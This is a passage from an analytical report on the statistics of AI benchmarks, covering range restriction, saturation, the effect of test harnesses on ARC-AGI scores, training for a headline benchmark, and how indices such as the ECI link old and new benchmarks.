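A benchmark's loading depends on the battery it belongs to and the set of AI models tested, so it can change when new models come out or an index maker revises the battery, even if the benchmark itself stays the same. The best single indicator in one year may be a poor one the next. The figures below for invented batteries and hypothetical cases are this report's own calculations.

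### Comparing AI models of the same generation

Buyers usually choose between AI models released within a few months of each other, but the samples used to estimate published loadings often span several years. Loadings are lower among models that are closer in capability, as the earlier GPQA Diamond example showed. Statisticians call this effect *range restriction*.

Suppose the factor's standard deviation halves and the unique variance stays the same. A benchmark with a loading of .85 starts with a communality of .7225 and a uniqueness of .2775. Halving the standard deviation divides the variance due to the factor by four, to .181, so the factor now explains .181 / (.181 + .2775), or 39%, of the benchmark's variance. The new loading is the square root of this proportion, .63.

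In a battery of three such benchmarks, a single benchmark reproduces the correlations better than a composite when the loading is below .76, and the loading has dropped below that level. In a battery of twelve, the threshold is .30, so the composite still reproduces them better.

| Sum of squared errors | Composite | Single benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Three benchmarks, full range | .05 | .08 |
| Three benchmarks, half the range | .24 | .11 |
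| Twelve benchmarks, full range | .07 | 4.42 |
| Twelve benchmarks, half the range | .34 | 6.27 |

The single benchmark would catch up only if the factor's standard deviation fell by about 80% in the larger battery, or by 28% in the smaller one.

The narrower range reduces the single benchmark's accuracy in ranking AI models more than the composite's. In battery B, the single benchmark's chance of putting two models in the right order falls from 82% to 72%, while the composite's falls from 94% to 89%.

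Range restriction alone divides every benchmark's ratio of communality to uniqueness by the same number, so the loadings keep their order and the same benchmark remains best. The order changes when something affects the benchmarks unequally, for example when one reaches its ceiling or developers start training for it.

### The same four benchmarks from 2019 to 2025

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute sorted AI models into four periods and ran a separate principal component analysis for each. Every analysis used the same four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).

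| Period | AI models | Mean correlation | First component's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | .72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | .90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | .73 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | .43 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that all developers were scaling up similar models in the second period, and that this improved every skill at once. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in the last period and did especially well on hard mathematics.

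The samples are far too small to establish this, and Krakauer calls the results provisional. If four AI models had random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still capture about 60% of the variance on average. The mean correlation of .43 is slightly better evidence that a common factor remained, but the mean correlation between random scores would vary around zero with a standard deviation of .24.

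The evidence for a second factor in the last period is no stronger. Krakauer reports an eigenvalue of 1.88 for the second component, which is inconsistent with the first component's 64% share of the variance. The eigenvalues for four benchmarks add up to 4, so the first component accounts for 2.56 and the second can be at most 1.44. The reported value is well above the cut-off of 1 in Kaiser's rule, but random scores for four models would often pass that rule too.

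Even if the fall from 92% to 64% is real, it may have happened because the four models of the last period were closer together in capability, not because AI models became more specialised. Halving the factor's standard deviation would by itself reduce the share from 92% to 76%, and reducing it to a little over a third of its original value would give 64%.

When Krakauer instead added the AI models to one growing sample in order of release, the first component's share stayed above 90% and ended at 93.3%. This is consistent with the 64%, because the pooled sample includes the large differences between generations. A writer could therefore cite the 93.3% to argue that a general factor dominates, or the 64% to argue that it is breaking up.

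### When scores reach the ceiling

A benchmark is *saturated* when the AI models under comparison all score near its maximum. In the results table published by ARC Prize, GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and three versions of Gemini 4 all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of its benchmarks. Because these five scores don't vary, they can't correlate with scores on other benchmarks, and ARC-AGI-1 has no loading among these models. It still separates the other models added to the table in October and November 2026, whose scores range from 22.7% to 96.5%.

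A benchmark can saturate quickly. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's annual contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The five models above also score close together on that benchmark, between 91.3% and 95.8%.

The S-shaped curve behind the ECI shows roughly how much information a benchmark loses near the top and bottom of its scale. A small gain in capability raises the expected score s in proportion to s(1 − s), which is .25 at a score of 50% but only .048 at 5% or 95%. The same capability gap that puts two AI models ten points apart in the middle of the scale puts them only about two points apart near either end.

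Chance errors also shrink towards the ends of the scale, but more slowly. If the limited number of questions were the only source of unique variance, a benchmark with a loading of .85 among models scoring around 50% would have a loading of only about .58 among those scoring around 5% or 95%. A very hard new benchmark can therefore be a poor indicator at first, a good one for some months and then a poor one again.

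*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has achieved. Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high values on its saturation index. The proportion was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant.

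The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with its standard error, which they calculate as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't distort the results. If the first model scores 90% and the fifth 86% on a benchmark with 1,000 questions, the index is .79, which counts as high saturation. With all 1,000 questions counted, the gap is 2.8 standard errors and the index is below .001. When they tried full question counts, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks was much the same. Their ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

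A saturated benchmark can still provide some information if analysts examine the solutions as well as the scores. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used only questions that the three best AI models of the previous half-year had all solved. A language model compared new models' correct solutions with those of older models and used the comparisons to estimate performance on harder questions. These estimates had less than a fifth of the squared error produced by assuming that every new model had the older models' average capability.

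However, the method did no better than this assumption in four of ten tests, which covered mathematics and science in different half-years. When the older models dated from late 2024, it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. The relationship between how a model solves easy problems and how well it does on hard ones had changed.

### One benchmark with two test setups

Score differences between harnesses, one source of a benchmark's unique variance, are still large on ARC-AGI-3 for newer AI models. Faisal reports scores with the standard harness and with the provider adapter, which preserves a model's reasoning between requests.

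| AI model | Provider adapter | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results table and was probably obtained with the adapter, because the table's figure for Gemini 4 Argon matches the one Faisal gives for the adapter. If so, GPT-6.2 Astra leads by two points with the adapter and trails by eleven without it. Saturation also depends on the setup, since the models are less than three points apart with the adapter and more than thirty apart with the standard harness.

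The harness can affect a model's score more than its reasoning effort does. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter with reasoning turned off. In the standard harness, ARC Prize measured 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum.

Outside researchers have found similar effects. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness in which the AI model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens in the game and uses it to plan. With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this harness and 95.35% with it. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers reran every game with a score below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

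If every AI model used an equally good harness, scores would rise together and the loading might hardly change. Mixing setups can lower the loading, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* contains results from different setups. For example, if half the models in a sample used an adapter that added one standard deviation to their scores regardless of capability, a loading of .85 would fall to .76.

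OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which setup to use when testing models on ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI argues that a benchmark always tests the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replies that it uses one standard setup, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* points out that commercial developers tailor their harnesses to each model.

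A buyer who will use the developer's own software has good reason to prefer the adapter score. But neither argument establishes which score better reflects general capability. To find out, a researcher would have to treat the two setups as separate benchmarks, test the same AI models with both, and estimate a loading for each.

### Training for the headline benchmark

Developers can also raise a headline score without improving much else. In the factor model, such a gain belongs to the part of the score that is unique to that benchmark.

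Contest entries are an extreme case because their designers openly optimise for one benchmark. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that uses a compressed version of an open AI model. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents write and test programs that solve the puzzles. For ARC-AGI-3, they keep files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses about each game. The system scored 87.22 and 75.56 on the two public leaderboards, which Frieder attributes to many separate design and training choices. Several of these choices suit ARC tasks, so they would probably raise the same model's scores much less in other areas, such as graduate-level science.

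Faisal mentions an even smaller model, with 76 million parameters and trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Reflection's much larger Beam 1.0 scored 23.5% in ARC Prize's own table. The scores come from different test sets, but even if they were directly comparable, few people would conclude that the smaller model was more capable in general.

If training for a benchmark raised every developer's scores by the same amount, the benchmark's loading would not change, but comparisons with older models would be misleading. Unequal gains add unique variance, which lowers the loading, and make one developer's models look better than they are. In battery B, raising a model's headline score by one standard deviation raises its estimated factor score by .85 if the estimate uses only that benchmark, and by about .10 if it uses all twelve benchmarks.

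The other benchmarks can help expose such a gain only if it is large. Predictions of one benchmark from the other eleven in battery B have a typical error of .55 standard deviations, so about one AI model in thirty would exceed its prediction by a full standard deviation even without special training.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. They think developers can adapt to a familiar format without seeing the questions. They also cite OpenAI's findings that some tests in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified reject correct solutions, and that scores increasingly reflect whether the relevant code was in a model's training data.

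A composite gives less protection if developers train for all of its benchmarks at once, because this would raise many scores together and a factor analysis would count the shared gain as part of the common factor. Krakauer notes that AI developers optimise against known benchmarks, a feedback loop that psychological testing does not have.

### Replacing benchmarks in an index

An index can outlast its benchmarks if its makers add new ones before the old ones saturate. Epoch AI designed the ECI to compare AI models over periods long enough for single benchmarks to saturate. Results from models tested on both old and new benchmarks link the two sets.

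Suppose two benchmarks follow the ECI's curve with a slope of 1, and the old one has a difficulty of 0. A model that scores 73% on the old benchmark has a capability of 1. If the same model scores 27% on the new benchmark, the new benchmark's difficulty is 2. A later model that scores 73% on the new benchmark has a capability of 3, even if nobody has tested it on the old one. Its expected score on the old benchmark would be 95%.

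The linking models need scores in the middle of both scales, because an error that turns 97% into 98% changes the estimated capability by .42, compared with .04 for an error that turns 50% into 51%. An index maker who waits until the old benchmark is saturated will get an unreliable link.

Replacing benchmarks deals well with saturation, and pooling many of them dilutes the effect of training for one. Pooling helps less with test settings that affect every benchmark. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum reasoning effort but ties with GPT-6.2 Astra one setting lower. The two models are level on the ECI.

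### Whether old and new benchmarks measure the same factor

Linking assumes that the old and new benchmarks measure the same thing in the same way. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes that they do so in the same way. If AI progress slowed while new benchmarks covered ever narrower ranges of capability, scores could keep rising at the same pace. The ECI can distinguish this from steady progress only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and slope.

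The first part of the assumption matters more for a common factor. ARC Prize says ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. Faisal says its successor, which ARC Prize hopes to launch in early 2027, will test whether AI systems can come up with new ideas. Researchers could use models with results on both benchmarks to place them on one scale, even if the benchmarks required different abilities.

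Small changes in the factor can add up to a large one. Suppose an index maker updates its battery five times, and each new battery's factor correlates .95 with the previous one. If the changes are unrelated to one another, the first and last factors correlate .77. If every change goes in the same direction, the correlation is about zero.

Analysts can check a link by estimating the loadings separately for each battery. If both batteries measure one factor, the correlation between an old benchmark and a new one should equal the product of their loadings. If both loadings are .85, that product is .72. If the batteries instead measure two factors that correlate at .80, the correlation between the benchmarks will be .58. The check requires many AI models with unsaturated scores on both batteries, and few models have them.

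If Epoch AI's "contingent" explanation of the correlations is right, even a link that passes this check may not hold for later models. When a developer improves only the ability that the new benchmarks test, the index will wrongly show a gain in general capability.

Comparing the index with results from outside it can reveal some of these problems. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six AI models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that top the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The highest score on a linked index therefore does not guarantee competence at a particular job, though this result does not show that the ECI ranks the models wrongly.
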